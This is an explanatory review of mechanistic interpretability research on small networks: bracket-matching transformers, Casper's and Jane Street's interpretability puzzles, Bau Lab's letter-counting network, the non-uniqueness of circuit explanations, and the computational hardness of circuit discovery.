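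Wen and colleagues also put the balance condition to practical use by adding a penalty to the training objective for pairs that failed to cancel. They tested the networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, longer than those in training. The penalty reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on the long strings, as the theory predicts, since small leftovers add up. In an appendix, however, they report no correlation between balance and accuracy on prefixes, which are strings that stop before all their brackets have closed.

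### What counts as myopic

Wen and colleagues call a method myopic if it looks at one part of a network in isolation, such as a single attention pattern or weight matrix. They use the balance condition to argue against reading attention patterns, and a separate theorem about pruning (setting chosen weights to zero) to argue against reading individual weight matrices. The theorem shows that one can almost always prune a sufficiently large transformer with random weights so that it closely approximates any given smaller transformer. It follows that two transformers can compute different functions even though each of their components matches a pruned version of the same component in the large network. A researcher who examined only one component of the large network could not tell which function it served. This is a weaker warning than the one about attention, because the theorem concerns random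 networks and does not show how often training leads to such cases.

Neither result rules out explanations that follow information through several parts. In the uneven head above, multiplying each attention weight by the contribution it carries would reveal the cancellation. Nanda and colleagues also followed information through several parts in their work on modular addition, where they traced the same waves from the embeddings to the logits and then removed them.

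*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces doubts about attention as an explanation to Jain and Wallace, who found in 2019 that very different attention weights could produce identical predictions. It describes how researchers then turned from viewing attention heads to intervening on them. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) defends attention by defining "efficient attention", a uniquely determined projection of the weights. This helps when several sets of weights are interchangeable within one network, but not with the bracket networks, where two networks have different attention and the rest of each network compensates.

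### Networks that do learn a stack

In some networks that match brackets, the attention pattern looks like the textbook method. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and about 135,000 parameters on sequences with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the most recent unclosed bracket. If attention had been spread evenly, that bracket would have received about 1.3%.

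They then tested whether the network needed this link. In four harder versions of the task, blocking it lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4. The attention pattern had correctly shown the information's route in these networks, but it took the intervention to establish that, because the pattern would have looked equally convincing if the information had reached the output by another route. One training run produced a different circuit that was about as accurate, with the specialised attention in the first layer.

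It is unclear why these networks learned a stack when others did not. One possible reason is the number of bracket types. With 20 types and 10 depths, the bookkeeping method needs 200 accounts, but these networks had at most 64 activations per position to store them. A stack-like head only has to pass on one bracket type at a time. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

The same experiments show that removing information can also mislead, by making it seem that the network doesn't use it. Sharma and colleagues could partly read the depth from the network's final layer, yet deleting it there barely affected the predictions. But when they edited the inputs to the attention scores, removing the directions found by their probes (simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from activations), attention to the right bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. The network probably uses this information to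 find the bracket and no longer needs it afterwards.

A stack-like description of a network can also be accurate on familiar strings and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied networks that resembled the construction by Yao and colleagues. They compressed the information that sets the second layer's attention to four dimensions, as researchers often do to make it easier to plot. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the compressed network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it. Replacing the attention with an idealised stack, in which each position attends to exactly one bracket, worked on new arrangements but slightly overestimated the original network's accuracy on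 deeper nesting.

### Whole-network methods and ordinary transformers

The theorem's assumptions do not quite fit the transformers used in language models. The proof concerns a layer that rescales the output of attention before combining it with anything else, whereas a standard GPT layer first adds the output to the existing activations. Under uniform attention, each unclosed bracket's share of the output shrinks as the string gets longer, and without the rescaling nothing compensates for this. Wen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that balance is not sufficient for such a layer.

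Even so, GPT-style networks sometimes solve bracket tasks with flat attention. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that translates an entire small transformer into a program, then removes every line it can while still matching the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs. For a network trained on one type of bracket with a maximum depth of four, four lines remained. The program averages over all the brackets so far with equal weights and compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It allows a closing bracket if more have opened than closed, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal.

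The networks for maximum depths of 2 and 12 used a more complicated variant, which attended unequally to opening and closing brackets and accounted for this in later steps. This resembles the uneven head in the table above, and Huang and colleagues could recognise it because they also had the later steps. Their method failed on the network for depth 3 and on every network in the study that did not generalise to longer inputs. The programs handle only one type of bracket, which requires a running count but not a stack, so they do not show how ordinary networks handle several types.

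The most direct reply to the argument against attention patterns is to use them to predict behaviour rather than to infer the mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge whether strings with one type of bracket were valid. Every invalid string in the training data had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed either by counting or by checking the nesting. Strings such as `())(` distinguish the two methods because they have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order.

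Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention distinguished the positions where more brackets had closed than opened. Networks in which a head did this on familiar strings were more likely to check the nesting on new ones. When the researchers forced every head to attend uniformly, accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6% on average. This fits the finding that uniform attention is enough to count brackets.

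On the new strings, the effect depended on the kind of head. Some heads always attended to the positions where the nesting had gone wrong, and networks with these heads did worse without them. Heads of a more common kind favoured different positions depending on how the string ended, and flattening the attention of these heads made their networks better at rejecting badly nested strings. This second pattern was a sign that a network had learned the nesting rule, even though the pattern interfered with applying the rule. Li and colleagues could recognise the sign only because they had hundreds of networks to compare and already knew how each one handled the new strings.

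## Puzzle networks whose rule was withheld

In every case so far, the researchers knew the rule behind the right answers before they looked inside the network. Nanda and colleagues could recognise the addition of angles because school trigonometry already described it. So it is hard to tell how well the same methods would work on a network that does something nobody has anticipated.

Some researchers have set puzzles by publishing a network and withholding part of the answer. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two in February 2023. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023), Casper complains that people in the field tend to pick tasks and networks that suit their tools, so a fair test needs someone else to pick them. Solvers had to find the rule that Casper had used to label the training data and explain how the network applied it. Stefan Heimersheim and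 Marius Hobbhahn won both contests after about 24 working hours on each, plus a few days for further tests and the write-up. Several other people told Casper that they had got stuck.

### An image classifier

One of Casper's networks sorted pictures of handwritten digits into class 0 and class 1, which did not correspond to particular digits. Casper revealed that the rule was simple, that the network got 95.58% of test images right, and that a certain picture of a 1 might help in working out the rule.

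In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023) started with the 200-unit layer just before the output. They found the two directions along which the activations varied most and plotted every image along them. The points formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They also generated an artificial picture for each unit that activated it strongly. Many of these pictures looked like a 1, and many others like a negative of a 1, with light and dark swapped. On the plot, Casper's hint picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay on the other arm.

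They concluded that 48 units respond to images similar to the hint picture, 31 respond to images similar to its negative, and the other 121 do nothing. If either group is active enough, the network outputs class 1. To turn this into a rule, they subtracted ½ from each pixel of the hint picture, multiplied the result by the matching pixel of the image being classified, and added up the products. They assigned class 0 if the total fell in a middle band. The rule agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

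Casper had used a different measure: the sum of the absolute differences between an image's pixels and those of the hint picture. Images with a small or large sum were in class 1. The two rules are nearly the same, because for a hint pixel c that is either 0 or 1 and an image pixel x between them,

|x − c| = c − 2x(c − ½)

Casper's sum is therefore a constant minus twice the solvers' total, apart from the few grey pixels in the hint picture. Casper confirmed the solution.

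Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested the mechanism by ablation. Setting units to zero gave misleading results, with almost every image ending up in class 1, because the 31 units have a resting value below zero. When they held the units at their lowest value instead, the results matched the explanation. On images resembling the negative, the network did no better than chance without the 31 units, while removing the 48 made hardly any difference. On images resembling the hint picture, the network did no better than chance without the 48, while removing the 31 made hardly any difference.

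Their strictest test was causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs wherever the explanation treats the inputs as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the network's labels should not change. About 93 to 94% stayed the same.

Casper considers this a clear success for mechanistic interpretability but regrets the hint. One person used the picture to find the labelling rule by trying inputs, without looking inside the network.

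### A grid of zeros and ones

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer with eight attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 units. It received two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 pairs and published a picture of the right answers and the network's answers for the entire grid. Solvers therefore had the complete table, but not the program that had generated it:

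1. Start with a score of 0, and add 3 if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to the score.
4. If y < 133 − x and the score is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Label the pair 0 if the score is negative and 1 otherwise.

The remainder in step 3 changes erratically as x increases, which produces irregular horizontal bars in the grid. The inequalities break up the bars along two curves and a diagonal line. The network labelled 98.6% of the grid correctly, and its mistakes lay near the curved boundaries.

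In a follow-up post with the same title, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not recover this program. They argued that nobody could recover it from the weights, because the network had memorised the shapes on the grid instead of learning the rule.

They began by fixing each head's attention weights at their average over all pairs. The network still labelled 92.7% of the grid correctly, so they treated the variation in attention as mostly noise. With attention fixed, the MLP receives the sum of a contribution from x and a contribution from y. Two directions in this sum settled almost all the labels. Along each one, the network adds a number for x to a number for y and compares the total with a threshold, so that the label is 1 if

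f₁(x) + g₁(y) > t₁ and f₂(x) + g₂(y) > t₂

The MLP only has to combine the two conditions. The formula matched 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers and 91.5% of the original network's. Each f and g is a list with one number for every possible input, and Heimersheim and Hobbhahn saw no equation that would produce these numbers.

They also used causal scrubbing here, swapping activations between inputs along the 126 other directions, and along the two important ones wherever the formula predicted no effect. After the swaps, 94% of the network's labels stayed the same. But the test began with the activations just before the MLP, so it supports the "and" in the formula but gives little evidence about whether the lists are memorised shapes.

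Casper declared the challenge solved, with a reservation. Casper thought the network labels a point by interpolating from nearby ones, and took this as evidence against the idea that neural networks generally learn neat programs like the one for modular addition. A single network trained on a deliberately awkward rule is weak support for such a general conclusion. Casper also wanted to know why the network had learned the irregular bars so well but made mistakes along the curves.

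### A second account of the same network

Rick Goldstein spent about a month on the same transformer after Casper published the rule. In *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023), Goldstein argues that the transformer does contain a coherent algorithm, which works row by row.

A row contains all the pairs with the same x. Its labels follow one of six patterns: they are all 0, all 1, change once in either direction, or change twice, starting from 0 or from 1. A network can label the row by storing its pattern and the values of y at which the label changes. For x = 40, the label is 0 up to y = 64 and 1 from 65 onwards, because 40² is less than 200√y only when y is above 64. A unit that computes ReLU(y − 64.5) is active for exactly the pairs in that row with label 1.

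Goldstein found MLP units that roughly fit this description. Some pushed entire rows towards 1, some pushed only the right-hand part of a row towards 1, and others pushed the left-hand or the right-hand part towards 0. Four units, one of each kind, reproduced 98.7% of the network's labels with the other 1,020 set to zero. Goldstein picked the four by hand, and they did poorly on many of the rows with two changes.

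The variation in attention also carried some information. With all eight heads fixed at their averages, 92.9% of the labels matched the original network's. Letting one particular head vary raised this to 97.1%, and letting a second vary as well raised it to 98.9%. These heads appear to pass on the value of y. A probe on the activations after the attention layer could recover x every time but y only 78% of the time. This suggests an answer to Casper's question. The bars depend on x, which reaches the MLP intact, whereas a curve's position within a row depends on y, which reaches it only approximately.

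In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) tested whether the row algorithm was complete by setting the weights of a small transformer by hand. The transformer, which had two heads and 26 MLP units, labelled all 12,769 pairs correctly. To achieve this, Goldstein had to distinguish stretches of equal labels that run to the edge of the grid from stretches that end at another change, a distinction missing from the original hypothesis.

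The hand-set network proves that a one-layer transformer can label the grid by rows, but the trained network could still do it another way. Goldstein looked for a difference by fitting a probe that predicts each network's answer from its activations after attention. The probe was right 85.2% of the time for the trained network and 75.5% for the hand-set one. Changing how the hand-set network combined x and y raised its figure to 84.0%, but Goldstein was still slightly less confident in the hypothesis after the experiment.

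The two accounts are more alike than their conclusions suggest. If g(y) rises steadily with y, the condition f(x) + g(y) > t means that y has passed a cutoff that depends on x. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn noticed that one of their lists for y does roughly rise. "Memorised shapes" and "stored cutoffs" may therefore partly describe the same numbers. Goldstein later suggested, similarly, that the network follows a row algorithm but finds the cutoffs by interpolation.

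They do disagree about attention, and Goldstein has the better evidence, since noise would be unlikely to matter so much more in two heads than in the other six. The formula with two conditions also does not easily explain rows that go from 1 to 0 and back to 1. Two steady cutoffs joined by "and" leave a single unbroken run of 1s, so these rows need irregular lists or further directions. But Goldstein knew the rule and drew its curves on the plots while interpreting them, so this account did not pass the test that Casper had designed. Casper found Goldstein's case compelling and remarked on how different the two accounts of the same process were.

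### A network with a password

No single check could show which account of the grid transformer was right. *Capture the flag mechanistic interpretability challenges* addresses this problem with a format from computer security contests, in which solvers must recover a string of text that they will recognise when they find it. The trading firm Jane Street published a puzzle of this kind in February 2025.

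Jane Street's network was built by hand, not trained, so it provides no evidence about the algorithms that training produces. It does show how someone can work out a rule from the weights when the outputs are useless. The network accepts up to 55 characters of text and outputs 0 for nearly every input, including "vegetable dog", the one example Jane Street gave.

The reason is that the network checks a password. It first computes the MD5 hash of the text, which consists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 255. The same text always has the same hash, but hash functions are designed so that nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. The network then compares the 16 numbers with 16 stored ones and outputs 1 only if they all match.

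There are 256¹⁶, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible hashes. Someone who tried a trillion random texts would almost certainly get a trillion zeros, and would get the same from a network with a different password or one that always outputs 0. Near misses don't help either. To compare a number v with the stored number t, the network computes

ReLU(v − t − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − t) + ReLU(v − t + 1)

which is 1 if v = t and 0 for every other whole number. It adds up the 16 results, subtracts 15, and turns negative totals into zero. A text that matches 15 of the numbers therefore gets the same answer as one that matches none. Jane Street designed the network so that gradients wouldn't lead back to the password either.

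In Jane Street's account, a university student called Alex started with the last two layers. All the weights were whole numbers, which showed that a person had designed the network. Alex worked out the comparison above and saw that the remaining problem was to make the earlier layers produce the stored numbers.

Alex first tried to solve this by computer, treating the network as a huge system of equations. Many units just copied a value from one layer to the next. Merging these and other redundant units cut the system from about two million units to 75,000, which was still too many. Alex then worked out the highest value each unit could reach and gave the problem to a program that searches for assignments of true and false. After a day, about 20,000 variables remained, and the search got no further.

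Because the puzzle was solvable but this kind of search had failed, Alex reasoned that the designer had probably used a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash. The widths of the layers also repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT confirmed that common hash functions work in repeated blocks. Alex ran some texts through the network, computed several kinds of hash for each, and found that only MD5 matched the activations near the end.

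This identification was based on a sample of inputs and did not hold for texts longer than 32 characters, for which the network produced the wrong hash. Alex spent two days matching the network's units to the variables of MD5 and traced the fault to the first seven layers, which did not correctly split large text lengths into separate bytes. Jane Street had not known about this error. The error did not help Alex find the password, which Alex eventually found by hashing pairs of common English words. An earlier attempt had failed because its list of 10,000 words was too short.

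The password was "bitter lesson", the title of an essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026) finds it in about 1.2 seconds by reading the stored hash from the second-to-last layer and ignoring most of the 2,721 layers of weighted sums. But that solution already assumes the hash is MD5 and tries phrases from Sutton's essay first. Alex needed many days. Much of what helped has no counterpart in a trained network, including the repeated blocks and the guess about the designer's intentions.

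### Counting distinct symbols

Bau Lab, a research group that studies the insides of neural networks, began a series of monthly puzzles with trained networks in 2026. The lab reveals each network's task and withholds only the method. AlgZoo, a collection of even smaller networks, does the same. The April puzzle, Bau Lab's *Max of List* (2026), was to work out how two transformers find the largest number in a list. The May puzzle, Bau Lab's *Count Unique Tokens* (2026), has a transformer that receives ten letters, each from a to j, and predicts how many different letters there are.

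The network has 9,600 parameters in two layers of four attention heads each, with no MLPs and no information about position except that each symbol can only attend to itself and earlier ones. It got every test sequence right. There are ten letters to detect and only eight heads, so the network can't use the obvious method of giving each letter its own head as a detector and adding up the results.

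According to *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a solution published online, the network divides the letters into four groups. Each head in the second layer handles one group and adds its count to the total.

| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | A second-layer head attends to b if it is present, and otherwise to a marker at the start |
| f | Another head attends to f if it is present, and otherwise to d, g or h |
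| a, d, g, h | Each first-layer head copies one of these letters to later positions, and a second-layer head reads the collected record near the end |
| c, e, i, j | Each first-layer head copies one of these letters to the answer position, which weakens a second-layer head's attention to the start marker |

Repeated letters don't raise the count, because attention weights add up to 1. Three copies of b share the attention that a single b would get, so the head outputs the same mixture.

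The method for c, e, i and j is the least obvious. The start marker pushes the prediction towards a low count. Each of these letters that appears cancels part of the signal directing attention to the marker, so the prediction rises by about one.

To check the grouping, the solution's author fixed each second-layer head at its average output. Accuracy fell to 0% on sequences containing letters from that head's group and stayed at 100% on the others. The predicted count dropped by roughly the number of different letters from the group in the sequence. Another test forced the head for a, d, g and h to attend to the last position not occupied by b or f, where the record should be complete. Accuracy stayed at 100%, but fell to 0.2% when the head was forced to attend to the first such position.

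These tests support each part of the explanation, but the solution does not include a test that replaces the whole network with the proposed algorithm and compares the answers. It is also vague about how the network turns the signals into exact counts. As the number of different letters from c, e, i and j rises from zero to four, the score that directs attention to the start marker falls from 19.2 to 11.6, 8.9, 6.3 and 3.6. The first drop is almost three times as large as the others, yet each letter has to add exactly one to the answer. The solution also does not explain what the head for a, d, g and h does when a sequence contains only b and f, and the position it is supposed to read therefore does not exist.

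Nobody has shown whether retraining the network would produce the same four groups. Bau Lab announced that its *Mech Interp Puzzles* series would take a summer break and post a new puzzle in September 2026, but the series does not appear to have resumed.

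## Counting every explanation of a tiny logic network

The solution to Bau Lab's letter-counting puzzle passed its tests, but a different explanation might have passed them too. Finding out would require testing every possible explanation, which is feasible only for a very small network. Méloux and colleagues did this in 2025 with small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all either true or false. XOR, for example, is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true.

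The search showed that the field's usual criteria do not single out one explanation. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. Several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match it in more than one place. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely, so these explanations were non-identifiable. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the search found incompatible explanations even for random networks.

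Researchers can look for an explanation bottom-up, by finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpreting its parts, or top-down, by proposing an algorithm and then looking for its intermediate results in the network's activations. A hand-built network for XOR is small enough to try both approaches on paper. It shows what the criteria for an explanation allow, but not how often training produces such cases.

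### Bottom-up: circuits and their interpretations

Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The network has four hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(a − b)

h₂ = ReLU(b − a)

h₃ = ReLU(a + b)

h₄ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

Its output is ½h₁ + ½h₂ + ½h₃ − h₄, and it answers "true" if the output is above ¼.

| Input (a, b) | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
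| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each of the four units can be kept or set to zero, which gives 16 combinations. Six of them leave all four answers correct. One of these six keeps only h₁ and h₂, and another keeps only h₃ and h₄, so two circuits with no unit in common both reproduce the network's behaviour.

Counting connections instead of units gives more candidates. The network has eight connections into the hidden units and four out of them, so there are 2¹², or 4,096, sub-networks. Of these, 134 give the correct output for every input. Most of the 134 contain unnecessary connections. Only five are minimal, meaning that removing any connection or group of connections causes a mistake. The two smallest have six connections each and are the same two pairs of units found earlier.

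Each circuit still needs an interpretation. In the circuit of h₁ and h₂, the first unit is active for "a and not b" and the second for "b and not a". The output could be either "h₁ or h₂" or "h₁ XOR h₂", because these gates differ only when both units are active, which never happens. A researcher may also read 0 as true and 1 as false in either unit or both, and adjust the gates to match. That makes four codings with two possible output gates each, or eight interpretations that fit every activation.

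A researcher can shorten this list by intervening to force both units to 1. The circuit then outputs 1, meaning "true", which fits "or" but not XOR. The usual inputs can't distinguish the two because none of them activates both units. The four remaining interpretations differ only in which value stands for true.

### Top-down: causal alignment

Two simple algorithms for XOR have different intermediate results. The first, called the cases algorithm here, computes "a and not b" and "b and not a", and returns true if either is true. The second, the exclusion algorithm, computes "a or b" and "a and b", and returns true if the first is true and the second is false.

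To test whether a network uses an algorithm, researchers assign each of the algorithm's intermediate results to a place in the network. They then run the network on one input, replace the activations in one of those places with those from another input, and compare the network's answer with what the algorithm would give after the same swap. If the answers agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm is causally aligned with the network. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the answers agree.

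Suppose that "a and b" is stored in h₄. On the input (0, 1), h₄ is 0 and the network outputs 1 (true). Copying in the value of h₄ from (1, 1) raises it to 1 and lowers the output to 0 (false). The exclusion algorithm gives the same answer, because "a or b" is still true but "a and b" is now true as well. The network matches the algorithm for all 16 pairs of inputs. The other intermediate result, "a or b", is stored in h₁, h₂ and h₃ together, since half their sum is 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for every other input. Replacing the values of these three units also gives the predicted answer for all 16 pairs.

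The cases algorithm seems to fail the same test. If h₁ stores "a and not b", only 13 of the 16 swaps agree. On the input (1, 0), setting h₁ to 0 should change the answer to "false", but h₃ keeps the output at ½.

But an intermediate result can also be spread over several units. If the swap changes h₁ and h₃ by the same amount, all 16 pairs agree, and the same works for "b and not a" with h₂ and h₃. Both algorithms are therefore perfectly aligned with the same network. Changing h₁ by 1 and h₄ by half as much in the opposite direction also gives the right answer for all 16 pairs, so the cases algorithm fits in more than one place.

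The freedom to choose places becomes too great if researchers allow any translation between activations and intermediate results. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, some translation then aligns any network with any algorithm. They also tried this on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". The untrained models could not do the task, but the alignment still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy because the translation was powerful enough to supply the missing computation.

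### Stricter criteria

Permitting only simple translations, such as the weighted sums that most researchers already use, avoids the absurd result for untrained models. Sutter and colleagues found that perfect alignment required less complex translations as training progressed, but they see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. The restriction also would not settle the XOR example, where both algorithms align through weighted sums.

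The usual extra criterion for circuits is size. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality and illustrates them with a network that XORs the outputs of six components. One component outputs x₂, two output x₁, two output x₁ XOR x₂, and one always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the whole network computes x₂. Checking all 64 subsets of the components gives these counts.

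| Requirement, in addition to computing x₂ | Subsets that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Quasi-minimal: removing some component breaks the circuit | 16 |
| Locally minimal: removing any single component breaks it | 8 |
| Subset-minimal: removing any group of components breaks it | 5 |
| Cardinally minimal: no working circuit is smaller | 1 |

The strictest requirement happens to leave only the component that outputs x₂, but it does not always leave a single circuit. The four-unit XOR network has two smallest circuits, which share no units. A smallest circuit also may not describe what the intact network does. In the XOR network, removing h₄ alone makes the answer for (1, 1) wrong. Someone who accepted the circuit of h₁ and h₂ as the explanation would not expect this, because that circuit does not include h₄.

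If several explanations fit because the data are too limited, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting which explanations researchers accept. If the network really contains several sufficient routes to an answer, the paper recommends intervening on it in more ways. The XOR network contains two such routes. Choosing a smaller circuit would hide one of them, whereas ablating units in various combinations reveals both.

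### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers think it doesn't matter that an explanation isn't unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats an explanation as a simplified model of the network, used to answer chosen questions about it. On this view, the researcher should specify in advance the questions, the form the explanation may take, and how to measure its errors. Two different explanations of the same network can then both be good.

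This works for the XOR network as long as the questions are stated. Both algorithms predict all four answers, so they are interchangeable for that purpose. But the exclusion algorithm also predicts what happens to (1, 1) when someone removes h₄, while the cases algorithm gives no reason to expect a change.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) raises a related objection to the pragmatic view. It considers a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Such success has to narrow the explanations down to ones that are empirically indistinguishable. Otherwise, an explanation that did well on the chosen tasks may fail on new cases. The paper also describes a common error, in which researchers show that a circuit exists and then call it the circuit for a behaviour. Researchers who hold the pragmatic view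 can avoid this error by claiming less.

### When different explanations are the same

Some of the explanations on a long list may be minor variants of each other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other.

By this rule, the two XOR algorithms are different, even though both fit the four-unit network. A network with only h₁ and h₂ has the same hidden activations for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so its hidden units can't store "a and b", and the exclusion algorithm doesn't fit. If two interpretations fit the same network, this shows only that their sets of possible networks overlap.

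Nobody can list all the networks that fit an interpretation, so the paper estimates equivalence from samples. The procedure takes two networks and makes variants of each by altering parts that don't affect the behaviour, so the variants keep the same interpretation. It then measures how well a linear formula can translate the activations of one network into those of another. If a network resembles the other network at least as closely as it resembles its own variants, the two original networks probably share an interpretation. The resulting score, called congruity, runs from 0 to 1.

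The paper tests this on Transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. Each algorithm was implemented in 100 different networks. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. On the sentence-completion task with John and Mary, it averaged 0.13 between the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families. Earlier circuit studies had found the same division.

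This method addresses a narrower question than the one Méloux and colleagues asked. It can indicate that two networks work alike, but it doesn't show how either works or distinguish between two algorithms that fit the same network. For language models, the researcher also needs to start with a circuit, to know which parts are safe to alter. And the result depends on how much detail one uses to describe the algorithms, as it did for the Clock and the Pizza.

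### Multiple circuits in language models

The problem also occurs in language models, although tiny logic networks might be unusually ambiguous. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers varied only how common the symbols were in the models' training data. They found the circuits with ACDC, a program that removes connections one at a time if doing so barely changes the output.

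Circuits for rare and common symbols had different connections, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models copy them in different ways. Connections found only for one group of symbols also helped with the others. In all models above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated runs on symbols of similar frequency produced different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the program picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

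They also checked whether their tests could detect a real difference. They trained six small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different parts. The tests found this difference in all six models. This makes the result for symbol frequency fairly convincing, although the tests could have missed small effects or differences within components.

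However, circuits aren't always interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also starts from the finding by Méloux and colleagues, but reports that its own alternative circuits did not work the same way. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether two circuits are the same mechanism.

The other 2026 evidence concerns individual units, or neurons. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) chose groups of 12 neurons in small language models and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In one test, Yavuz in effect asked the models to name the villain in the story whose main character is Simba. The models answered "Scar", but their preferred answer changed to "Simba" when Yavuz copied in the neurons' activations from a question about the main character. Copying four of the 12 neurons was enough in one model, seven in another and eight in a third.

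Of 28 such questions in which the full group of neurons changed the answer, 17 had at least two non-overlapping subsets that each changed it. This was true of 13 of the 15 questions on which the model had been less confident, and 4 of the 13 on which it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after looking at some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. The counts also cover only the selected neurons, so other subsets that change the answer may exist elsewhere in the models.

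In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The model worked worse without the 12 neurons, but their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. A researcher who only zeroed the neurons might wrongly conclude that they held the relevant fact.

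### Why nobody can list the explanations of a large network

Yavuz could test every subset because there were only 12 neurons to choose from. A network with n connections has 2ⁿ sub-networks, so each additional connection doubles the work. A network with 100 connections would have about 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need around 40 trillion years to check them all.

A cleverer search might avoid checking them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much such a search could help. They asked how the work needed to answer various questions about an MLP's circuits grows with the size of the network. A circuit is sufficient here if it gives the network's answer when everything else is removed.

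| Question | For one given input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many such circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | Solvable in polynomial time | Unknown |

A problem is solvable in polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Solving logical formulas like those Palumbo and colleagues studied is, in its general form, one of these problems. If any NP-complete problem had a polynomial-time method that always worked, all of them would. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

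Finding a circuit that works for all inputs is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. It has to match the network on every combination of input values. XOR has four combinations, but a network with 50 true-or-false inputs has about 10¹⁵. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of this form, which ask whether something exists that works in every case. The class #P concerns counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.

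Adolfi and colleagues also showed that the search for small circuits stays hard if the network has few layers, and that accepting a circuit close to the smallest size doesn't make it easy. It helps to look instead for a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one component it can't work without. A researcher can put the components in any order and remove more and more of them in that order. With none removed the answer is right, and with nearly all removed it is usually wrong, so at some point removing one more component breaks the circuit. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in about ten checks for 1,000 components. The resulting circuit may still contain hundreds of components that do nothing.

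Adolfi and colleagues think this explains the mixed record of programs such as ACDC. These programs run in polynomial time, so they are unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can look convincing on the tested inputs but still fail on others or contain many unnecessary parts.

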